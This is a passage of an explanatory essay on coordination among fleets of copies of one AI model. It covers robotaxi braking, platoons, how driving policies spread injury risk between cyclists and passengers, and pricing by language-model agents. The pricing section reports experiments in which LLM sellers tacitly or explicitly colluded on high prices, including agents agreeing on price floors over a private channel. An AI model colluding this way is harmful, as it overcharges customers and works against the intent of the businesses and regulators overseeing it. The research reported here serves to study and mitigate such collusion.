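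Some of this information is available without messages. A rear-facing radar can measure the speed and distance of the car behind. A robotaxi that recognises another car from its own fleet also knows what brakes that car has and what policy it runs. It still can't tell how heavily loaded the other car is, how worn its tyres are or whether it has detected the emergency.

With a larger gap, the cars need to know much less about each other. In both examples, a gap of 17.2 metres between cars 2 and 3 would let all three brake fully without touching. At 20 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.86 seconds, which is still a short gap by human standards. With the short radio delays in the first row of the delay table, 10.9 metres would be enough. Fast warnings therefore reduce the gap needed by about 6 metres per car, even if the cars haven't agreed that car 2 should brake gently.

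Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024) argue in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* that excessive gaps between vehicles are impractical because they reduce traffic flow. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 m/s, widening every gap from 10 to 17.2 metres reduces a lane's capacity from 4,800 to about 3,200 cars an hour. People choose between traffic flow and safety long before any emergency, so a fleet's owner can't excuse a crash merely by showing that the cars distributed the harm well once the crash was unavoidable.

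#### Lost messages

The 2024 study also tests what happens when warnings go missing. Under ordinary braking, cars 2 and 3 brake fully as soon as they receive a warning. Under agreed braking, they wait for a scheduled moment, and car 2 then brakes at a rate chosen to reduce expected harm. In one example, agreed braking reduced expected harm from 2.66 to 0.18 and raised the chance of avoiding a crash from about 15% to 94%.

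In another example, agreed braking always led to a crash, while ordinary braking avoided one 1.8% of the time. But agreed braking kept the total harm to 2 or less in 88.7% of cases, compared with 1.8% for ordinary braking. If policies were compared only by how often they avoid a crash, ordinary braking would be chosen here, even though it is much worse.

These results compare two ways of using radio messages. In both, cars 2 and 3 brake only after a warning arrives, because Sidorenko and colleagues left out cameras and radar. When messages fail, a car that could detect the brake lights ahead would do better than their ordinary-braking car, so the results don't measure how much a radio adds to a car with good sensors.

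#### Human drivers

Agreed braking can cause more harm than full braking if the car behind doesn't take part. Suppose car 2 in the first example brakes at a gentle 4.9 m/s², expecting car 3 to respond within 0.8 seconds, but car 3 has a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds. Car 3 hits car 2 at 6.1 m/s and pushes it into car 1 at 7.8 m/s, for a total harm of 13.9. If car 2 had braked fully, the total would have been 9.4.

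Gentle braking is still a good choice when the car behind is likely to respond in time. It prevents a harm of 5.7 when the plan works and adds 4.6 when it fails, so it has the lower expected harm unless the plan fails more than about 56% of the time. Occasional lost messages are therefore not a strong objection to agreement between two robotaxis. But car 2 shouldn't assume that an agreement exists on a road where nearly every car behind has a human driver and no radio.

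#### Other makes and false messages

Cars of different makes can cooperate only if they use the same radio technology and interpret messages in the same way. In Europe, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* describes common specifications meant to let cars cooperate across brands and countries. To coordinate their braking, cars would also need a common rule for choosing which cars brake gently.

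Rival makers may have a reason to make their cars misreport how hard they can brake. If car 3 reported that it could brake at only 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, the range of braking that appears safe for car 2 would shrink from 4.46–5.34 to 4.46–4.86 m/s². Car 2 would then leave more room behind it and less in front. Two cars have no such conflict of interest if their owner counts harm to both equally, so honest messages are more likely within a fleet than between fleets.

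Digital signatures can show that a message came from an approved device, but not that its content is true. A broken sensor or a hacked car can produce a false report with a valid signature. In 2025, 5GAA worked on managing the credentials behind such signatures and on ways for vehicles to assess how far to trust one another. False messages are especially serious for a fleet because copies tend to react alike. A fake hazard warning that makes one copy brake could make every copy within range brake.

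A cautious policy would treat messages differently depending on how they would change a car's braking. A car could slow down early in response to a warning, provided that the car behind has room. It would need confirmation before following a message to brake less than its own sensor readings warrant, because acting on such a message when it is wrong can cause a second collision.

### Platoons

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and adjust their speeds automatically. Even if nobody brakes hard, small changes in speed can grow from car to car because each car responds late and then has to make up for the delay. This happens in the stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24.

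A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose each car accelerates or brakes at k times the difference in speed between the car ahead and itself, as it was θ seconds ago. If the leader's speed rises and falls in a regular wave with angular frequency ω (2π divided by the time one wave takes), each follower multiplies the size of the wave by

k / √(k² + ω² − 2kω sin ωθ).

If kθ is greater than one half, this factor exceeds 1 for slow enough waves, so they grow along the line; otherwise no wave grows.

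If k = 1 per second and the wave has a period of about six seconds (ω = 1), a delay of 0.8 seconds makes each car multiply the wave's amplitude by 1.33, so a 1 m/s change in the leader's speed becomes 4.2 m/s at the fifth follower. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the factor is 0.79, and the fifth follower's speed changes by 0.3 m/s.

Messages can shorten the delay because a car can signal that it is about to brake before its speed visibly changes. The leader can also send its message to the whole platoon at once. If each car had to wait 0.8 seconds to see the one ahead respond, the fifth follower would start braking four seconds after the leader, whereas a broadcast lets all five start at almost the same time.

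A platoon without messages can still be stable if each car responds more gently. In the model, k = 0.6 is low enough to keep the platoon stable with a delay of 0.8 seconds. But gentler responses take longer to correct a difference in speed, so the cars need larger gaps. A platoon that loses its radio link therefore has to spread out, and it is safest to start before any car needs to brake.

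## How a fleet distributes risk and harm among people

Emergency braking determines within seconds who gets hurt on one road. Ordinary driving also shifts risk from one person to another, through settings such as how much room a car leaves when passing a cyclist.

One human driver passing too close usually causes no harm, but a developer who builds that habit into a policy makes the choice for every copy on every trip. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a Google patent for a car that, when it is between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, though neither group had agreed to this. The patent doesn't show that any car on the road drives this way.

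Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call such a choice a statistical trolley dilemma. In the original trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto a track where it will kill one. A single trip past a cyclist doesn't resemble that, but Krügel and Uhl (2024) explain in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that if the same situation occurs a million times, some collisions are bound to happen, and the policy influences who is in them.

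### A quarter of a metre, 100 million times

Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year on roads with a barrier down the middle. Each car carries one passenger, and giving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to the barrier. The table shows expected injuries per year, with figures invented so that different rules lead to different answers.

| Distance from the cyclist | Cyclists | Passengers | Total |
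|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| 1.25 m | 66 | 18 | 84 |
| 1.5 m | 54 | 34 | 88 |
| 1.75 m | 47 | 56 | 103 |
| 2.0 m | 43 | 85 | 128 |

Widening the passing distance from 1.0 to 1.25 metres lowers the cyclist's risk of injury by about half a millionth per pass. A private driver who passes 200 cyclists a year would have to keep the wider distance for some 9,300 years to prevent one cyclist's injury. Across the fleet, the same change means eight more injured passengers and 54 fewer injured cyclists every year, though nobody could ever identify the cyclists who benefited.

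### Five rules and five positions

Minimising total harm means choosing the 1.25-metre position, because every other position injures more people. Goodall objects to this utilitarian rule with the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that always minimises harm will hit the one with the helmet, so the rule penalises people for protecting themselves.

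The philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society gives priority to the worst off, and that principle favours 1.5 metres. At 1.25 metres the worst off are the cyclists, with 66 injuries. At 1.5 metres the group with more injuries has 54, the lowest such figure of any option, though there are four more injuries in total.

Equal risk leads to 1.75 metres, where 47 cyclists and 56 passengers get hurt, a difference of only nine. At 1.5 metres, 54 cyclists and 34 passengers get hurt. Choosing 1.75 metres therefore spares seven cyclists but injures 22 more passengers, and the worse-off group has 56 injuries instead of 54. Anyone who favours 1.75 metres has to value equality for its own sake.

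Giving strict priority to unprotected people leads to a position of 2.0 metres, but moving there from 1.75 metres spares four cyclists and injures 29 more passengers. A milder rule gives cyclists extra weight, which is easy to defend if their injuries are more severe. If one injured cyclist counts as much as two injured passengers, the best position is 1.5 metres. The best position becomes 2.0 metres only if one injured cyclist counts for more than seven injured passengers.

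Priority for passengers leads to 1.0 metre. Compared with 1.25 metres, it spares eight passengers and injures 54 more cyclists.

A designer can also combine these concerns. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes an Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim to safety that is stronger the worse their injury would be. A "valence" then adjusts the claim for the kind of person, such as a pedestrian or the car's own passenger. The car compares individual claims without adding them up, so the totals of 84 and 88 wouldn't affect its choice. If a collision would hurt the cyclist more than the passenger, the theory favours a wider gap unless the designer has given the passenger a high enough valence.

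The answer also depends on whether the rule compares risk per pass or per person. Suppose the 100 million passes involve one million cyclists and five million passengers. At 1.75 metres, cyclists and passengers face nearly equal risks per pass, but an average cyclist's yearly risk is 47 in a million and an average passenger's is 11 in a million. When risk is measured per person, both equality and concern for the worst off lead to 2.0 metres.

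### Turning the rules into a planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software from the Technical University of Munich that weighs several of these rules at once. The car generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path, multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless nothing better exists. For the rest, it calculates a risk cost

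J = w₁·J₁ + w₂·J₂ + w₃·J₃ − w₁·J₄,

and adds costs for lost time and discomfort. The w's are weights, and the other terms are:

- J₁, the average risk of all road users;
- J₂, the average difference in risk between any two of them;
- J₃, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is;
- J₄, a discount for risks that people have brought on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

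In the lane example, J₁ is half the sum of the two risks and J₂ is the gap between them. J₃ favours slowing down, but it is nearly the same for all five positions, because hitting a cyclist at a given speed does about the same harm however much room the car meant to leave. Without J₃ and J₄, the result depends on the weight given to equality (w₂) relative to average risk (w₁). If w₂ is less than about 7% of w₁, the planner chooses 1.25 metres. Between 7% and 68% it chooses 1.5 metres, and above that 1.75. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, which here would mean 1.75 metres, but they say road users should settle the weights by social consensus.

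Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The 100 highest risks to the car were similar under both planners, but the 100 highest risks to pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car were clearly lower under the ethical planner. In the simulated crashes, harm to vulnerable road users was similar under both, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk estimates. The other road users followed fixed paths, so the tests left out the discount for responsibility, which is perhaps the hardest part to get right because a car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

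*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the first three terms in a learned driving policy, which builds the trade-off into every copy.

Another weakness is that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from its own car's perspective. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that a driver with an automated car in their blind spot faces more uncertainty than that car does. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that considered only its own car's risk with one that also considered risk from other road users' perspectives. The second planner raised its own car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's risk by 8.4 to 22.3%. A purely altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on its own car.

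In one study, a car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. The car couldn't exchange messages with them. Copies in the same fleet could share their planned paths, which would reduce uncertainty about each other's movements and might make the same manoeuvre safer for both cars.

### What official guidance permits

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must put people before property and must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This rule clearly protects someone on the pavement, but a cyclist is harder to classify because cyclists take part in traffic while adding little danger to it. The commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous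 Driving Act of 2021, according to Kirchmair (2023) in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

An expert group that advised the European Commission went further on everyday driving. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), the experts recommend comparing the harm each type of road user suffers with the time they spend on the road. The experts add that if cyclists suffer disproportionately, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, provided the total harm to other road users does not rise above its current level.

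Suppose human drivers on the same trips would injure 90 cyclists and 30 passengers a year. At 1.0 metre the fleet would injure more cyclists than that, and at 1.5 metres or more it would injure more passengers. Only 1.25 metres leaves neither group worse off. Requiring that neither group be worse off prevents the fleet from making cyclists safer by injuring more passengers than human drivers would, but it also makes today's division of harm the starting point, even if that division is unfair.

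The group treats a crash dilemma as a "limit case" of risk management. If a car followed the principles of risk distribution until the dilemma arose and could not reasonably have avoided it, the group considers the car's behaviour acceptable by default. Slowing down early is therefore better than any rule for choosing a victim.

Slowing down delays passengers. Goodall reports that in 2015, when the U.S. Department of Transportation compared lost time with lives saved, it valued an hour of one person's time at $13.30 and preventing a death at $9.4 million. If every car in the example waited ten seconds for a wider stretch of road, passengers would lose about 278,000 hours a year, worth $3.7 million. By these values, the wait is worthwhile if it prevents more than one death every two and a half years.

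### Choices that cars can only make together

Suppose that braking both cars on the icy road described earlier would give A's one passenger and B's four a 5% chance each of serious injury. If A steers into the ditch instead, its passenger has a 10% chance and B's four are safe. Steering reduces the expected number of serious injuries from 0.25 to 0.10 but doubles the risk to A's passenger. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) likewise trained the middle car in the three-car braking problem to minimise the harm to all three.

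*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2019) examines how joint decisions by cars affect a promise to protect passengers. In its example, two self-driving cars are about to hit four pedestrians and cannot stop. Each can go straight, pull left, or pull right into a bus. If both go straight or both pull left, the pedestrians die. If one goes straight and the other pulls left, the cars collide head-on, which kills their passengers but spares the pedestrians. Acting alone, a car can guarantee the pedestrians' survival only by hitting the bus, which kills its own passengers and some of those on the bus.

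In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager said that the company's cars should save "the one in the car" first. The company later retracted this, saying that German law doesn't permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. Suppose both cars follow the manager's rule. If it applies to each car separately, the cars could agree on the head-on collision without breaking it, because neither going straight nor pulling left is certain, by itself, to kill a car's own passengers. If it applies to their joint decision, it forbids the collision and the pedestrians die.

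Under a rule for the whole fleet, a company that wants to save as many of its customers as possible might sacrifice one passenger to save two in another of its cars. Naumov and Yew note that this seems to contradict the original promise. A person who pays for a ride presumably takes that promise to mean that the company will protect them personally, rather than its customers on average.

Cars from different companies must first agree on a rule for distributing risk and harm. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, warns that these cars may have different ethical guidelines built in. A company whose car would swerve into a ditch to protect a rival's passengers would want assurance that the rival's cars would do the same.

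A fleet can also even out burdens over time, which separate drivers can't. Suppose cars from an upper and a lower district meet a million times a year in situations where one car has to take a 1-in-100,000 risk of injuring its passenger. If the car from the upper district always takes the risk, that district has all ten expected injuries. If the districts alternate daily, each has five. The total doesn't change, and the cars only need to know the date to coordinate. But alternating makes sense only if the two risks are about equal, and a fleet can't make up for an injury that has already happened.

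### Consent and the duty to passengers

Passengers might agree in advance to a rule that could one day work against them. On the icy road, a customer who was equally likely to be any of the five people would have a 2% chance of injury under the ditch rule and a 5% chance if both cars braked, which is a good reason to accept the ditch rule.

This argument fails for someone who always rides alone. If the emptier car always takes the ditch, that person's risk in each such encounter is 10% instead of 5%. A rule that benefits customers on average therefore doesn't have the consent of each customer. At the least, a company would have to tell customers about the rule before they ride, and it might choose a milder one to protect those who always ride alone.

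Evans and colleagues think a passenger may reasonably expect some partiality, because the car acts on the passenger's behalf in traffic. They treat this as one consideration among several, which need not override everyone else's safety. Robotaxi passengers also seem to merit special care from the company because they can't inspect the driving policy or take the wheel. But they chose the trip and benefit from it. A cyclist on the same road gets nothing from the trip and never agreed to the passengers' contract with the company, so that contract cannot justify imposing more risk on cyclists.

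### Personal ethics settings

Letting passengers choose the rule could be one way to obtain consent. In 2017 Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let people set their car anywhere between altruistic and selfish. Lin had already rejected adjustable settings in 2014, in *Here's a Terrible Idea*.

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose these are the injury risks of one car's passenger, per million trips:

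| | Other cars impartial | Other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 10 | 13 |
| Own car selfish | 9 | 12 |

A passenger who chooses the selfish setting lowers their own risk by 1, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 12 instead of 10. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting for all cars would be in people's own interest, even if it might sometimes sacrifice them.

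In a robotaxi fleet the company makes this choice, and a large company has a different incentive. With the same numbers, if a fleet makes up a share m of traffic, switching it to the selfish setting lowers each passenger's risk by 1 through their own car and raises it by 3m through the fleet's other cars. The switch therefore helps passengers only if the fleet makes up less than a third of traffic. A dominant company would have a reason to make its cars considerate towards each other, but not towards cyclists and pedestrians, because the risk to them doesn't fall on its passengers.

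*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the vehicles should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. Developers could leave out any explicit weighing of one person against another, but they would still have to choose a lane position, and every position in the example divides the injuries in some way. In *'That's just weird'*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts who develop, deploy or regulate such vehicles. A common theme was that humans will ultimately be responsible for how the vehicles behave in collisions.

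### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many critics think the attention to dilemmas is misplaced. Krügel's 2024 dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, collects their objections. Himmelreich argues that trolley problems rarely occur, because a car with enough control to choose between victims could usually avoid the crash. Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response because of how cars behave when they swerve. Others object that trolley problems offer two choices with known outcomes, while real drivers have many options with uncertain outcomes.

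These are good reasons not to design a fleet around choosing victims. They don't apply to the lane example, where nobody faces certain death, there is no emergency and the choice isn't about braking. Goodall similarly replies that the distance a car keeps from pedestrians and from the car ahead always carries some risk, and that once software sets these distances, any imbalance in risk becomes an imbalance in actual crashes.

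*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) disputes part of this. It argues that in regular driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, and that claims conflict only in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision. This is plausible if a claim to safety means a claim to an acceptably low risk. On a road with enough room, the car may be able to keep the risks to both the cyclist and the passenger that low. But somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable, and on a narrow road the car may not be able to keep both risks below that level. Even waiting behind another vehicle, which may carry little risk at first, can become unsafe if the car hesitates too long, according to experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025).

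The critics are right that ordinary safety work can matter more for the total number of injuries. In the example, choosing 1.25 metres over 1.5 prevents four injuries a year, and better sensors that prevented 5% of injuries at either position would prevent about as many. The position mainly affects who gets hurt. Moving from 1.25 to 1.5 metres means 12 fewer injuries a year in one group and 16 more in the other.

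### What people say they want

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online studies in which a car could save pedestrians by sacrificing its own passengers. Participants thought the sacrifice more moral the more pedestrians it saved. They wanted other people to buy cars that would make it, but for themselves they preferred cars that always protected passengers. They also disapproved of laws to enforce the sacrifice, which is a difficulty for Gogoll and Müller's solution.

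The Moral Machine, an online experiment, later collected almost 40 million judgments on unavoidable crashes from volunteers in 233 countries and territories, who could each take part as often as they liked. They strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old. The last preference conflicts with the German commission's ban on distinguishing by age, so a fleet may be barred from using a popular rule.

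Krügel and Uhl studied everyday risk. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it sideways in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. People moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. When the number of passengers changed from one on each side to five against one, the average position shifted by about nine steps if the self-driving car was empty and six or seven if participants imagined themselves inside it. The difference between the empty and occupied cars was not statistically significant, so people seemed willing to accept some extra risk for others.

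They apparently understood what they were giving up. In a follow-up, 51 people had to place the car where they themselves would be safest, and on average they put it almost exactly in the middle. But the main sample was selective. According to an earlier version of the study (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), 4,104 people began, and only those who answered two control questions correctly could finish.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, most people weighed the severity of accidents against their probability instead of only minimizing the probability. Participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability justified. Krügel and Uhl also report that the social dilemma disappeared in everyday situations.

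The question participants were asked may partly explain that last result. The German participants said where a car should drive, whereas the conflict in 2016 appeared when people considered which car they would buy. A passenger who approves of giving way to a fuller car might still choose a company that promises never to do so.

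## Pricing by copies of one model and the question of collusion

If competing shops let copies of one model set their prices, the copies might stop undercutting one another, at the customers' expense, without anyone intending it.

### When undercutting pays

Suppose two online shops sell similar phone cases, which cost them $1 each. A shop that charges p dollars while its rival charges r sells 9 − 3p + 2r cases a day. The numbers are invented, but the formula has the same form as the one in the model from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

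The competitive price is $3. If one shop charges $3, the other can do no better than charge $3 too, and each earns $12 a day. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would choose, is $5, and each shop then earns $16. If the shops consider only these two prices, their daily profits are as follows, with A's first:

| | B charges $5 | B charges $3 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $5 | 16, 16 | 0, 20 |
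| A charges $3 | 20, 0 | 12, 12 |

On a single day this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both shops charge $3. Shops that compete every day can deter each other from undercutting. Suppose each charges $5 until one of them undercuts, after which both charge $3 for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Undercutting gains $4 today and loses $4 on every later day, a loss worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today. So undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least 1/2.

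In general, let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit while both shops keep the high price, and N the competitive profit. The high price lasts only if both shops are patient enough that

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The rival also has to notice the cut before it can punish it. If it notices with probability ρ, the threshold becomes (D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − N)]. At ρ = 0.25, a shop needs a δ of at least 0.8 to resist undercutting.

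Copies that always chose the same price would need no patience to keep prices high. If one shop cut its price to $3, its rival would do the same at the same time, and the shop would earn $12 instead of $20. In practice, copies working for different shops see different sales figures, so they may not choose the same price.

Economists often measure collusion with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

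The index is 0 at the competitive price, here $3, and 1 at the monopoly price, here $5. If both shops charge $4, each earns $15 and the index is 0.75, even though the price is halfway between the two. If both charge $7, they sell so little that each earns $12, and the index is 0 again. A low index can therefore mean either competition or prices so high that customers have left.

### From Q-learning to language models

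In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the classic experiment on pricing programs. Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each program tried different prices and updated its estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, according to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

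Economists still disagree about how to interpret such results. Lee cites studies in which seemingly collusive prices arose because the programs hadn't experimented enough to find better ones. Q-learning sellers also need long training, which makes them less practical for shops.

Language models don't need that training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market in work first released in 2024. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see up to 100 past rounds and its own notes from the previous round, but did not know the demand formula and could not message the other.

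The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but the first warned against undermining profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price.

Fish and her colleagues also tested what caused the high prices. They rewound finished markets, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the next step again. Prices rose significantly, so worry about price wars was at least part of the cause.

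The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. With the first prompt, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the second prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

In 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups by placing three to eight agents in a pricing game. All had the same wholesale price of 10, and each was told to maximise its own profit. In some runs they also had a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

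When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed price floor, because sellers of identical goods competing fiercely would also match prices, but at a level much closer to 10.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the main versions of these experiments, every seller ran the same model. That could help them collude, since sellers with the same decision rule are likely to settle on the same price and to predict one another well. To test this, researchers have to make the sellers differ.

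Keppo and colleagues used agents based on an open DeepSeek reasoning model. They ran ten markets under each condition, each for up to 1,000 rounds. Each agent's prompt set its patience, δ, to 0.95 for patient agents or 0 for impatient ones. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

| Two sellers | Price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
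| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |

Differences in patience and data reduced prices, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that an impatient seller makes collusion impossible, and prices still stayed 10% above the competitive level. Part of that gap may come from ordinary competition. In the phone-case example, a shop that cares only about today and can choose any price would respond to a rival's $5 price by charging $3.67, not $3.

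Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented prices from settling. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly lowered prices, although they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. So models can differ a lot in ability and still keep prices high.

Keppo and colleagues also report that prices rose to 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, then fell to 11% above it with four and 3% with five. These percentages use the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 for every market, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers with the same demand settings, which puts the four-seller price of $1.63 about 23% above it. The same demand formula gives about $1.31 for five sellers, and the lowest final price in the five-seller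 markets, $1.51, is still 15% higher. Adding sellers weakened collusion, since the five-seller markets never settled, but it helped customers less than the original percentages suggest.

### Mixing models from different companies

Lee varied which models ran the sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds. Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times and measured the last 50 rounds. In the mixed markets, either two models ran two sellers each or all four models ran one each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

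| Models in the market | Profit index | Average price | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
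| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The most collusive market was a mixed one, but the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with all four models had an index of only 0.02. Its difference from the unmixed average looks significant by itself (p = 0.017) but not after correcting for testing seven mixtures (p = 0.117).

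The GPT row shows why the profit index should be read together with the price. The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because prices in most of their markets drifted far above the monopoly price. In four of the Gemini markets, all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers hurt both themselves and their customers by copying one another's habits.

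Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell, and Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing them after round 30. From then on, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18% of the time.

Fear of punishment can't fully explain the prices in the settled markets. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, and retaliation would often have been slow. Most sellers didn't try cutting their price. Prices like these come partly from correlated habits rather than coordination, although the sellers responded to one another more during the early rounds.

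In the mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices high did not profit most. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini kept the price high, while its partners charged a few cents less and took more customers.

### Shared prompts and other deployment choices

Companies that use the same model may also use the same instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two competing agents the same prompt. After each set of simulated markets, another language model read the complete records and revised the prompt to improve profits. A rule barred it from using the prompt to pass secrets.

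After three revisions, prices were more stable and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. Total profit didn't change significantly, so the revisions mainly made the sellers' success steadier and more even. The revised prompt also worked in markets the optimiser hadn't seen. It contained general advice, such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival. The agents shared a prompt both before and after the revisions, so the experiment measures the effect of optimising a prompt, not of sharing one.

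Identical sellers can also compete hard. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price each round could keep prices high against their own copies. Other agents saw only a summary of how their own prices had performed and, every 25 rounds, chose the probability of charging each price. These agents moved towards the competitive price against their own copies.

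Using copies of one model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices, which also depend on the model's tendencies, its instructions and the information it receives. But sharing a model does affect how far its tendencies spread. If shops in a thousand towns adopt a model that tends to keep prices high, customers in all those towns may pay more at once, whereas a variety of models would probably leave some towns with competitive prices. With a shared model, the developer could also change prices in all the towns with one update.

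### How close the simulated markets are to real ones

Simulated sellers usually have equal costs, one product each and a fixed set of competitors. Real shops sell thousands of products, face new entrants and may not learn a rival's price until days later. Their managers can also overrule the software. Bichler and colleagues note that some commercial systems let agents prepare price changes for a person to approve.

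Some of these differences would make collusion harder. Garra added a third seller that chose prices at random, and prices fell below the competitive benchmark for that market. In the same study, a warning in the prompt reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Charging the sellers for the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to the competitive level.

Other differences could make real collusion easier, since real companies can communicate, buy the same data and hire the same supplier. The best field evidence concerns older software. In a study of German petrol stations, cited by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that margins in local two-station markets rose only after both stations had adopted pricing software. This is consistent with the programs responding to each other, but it doesn't show that both stations ran the same program.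 Keppo and colleagues say that pricing by language models is too recent for large-scale public data to exist.

### Agreements and common suppliers

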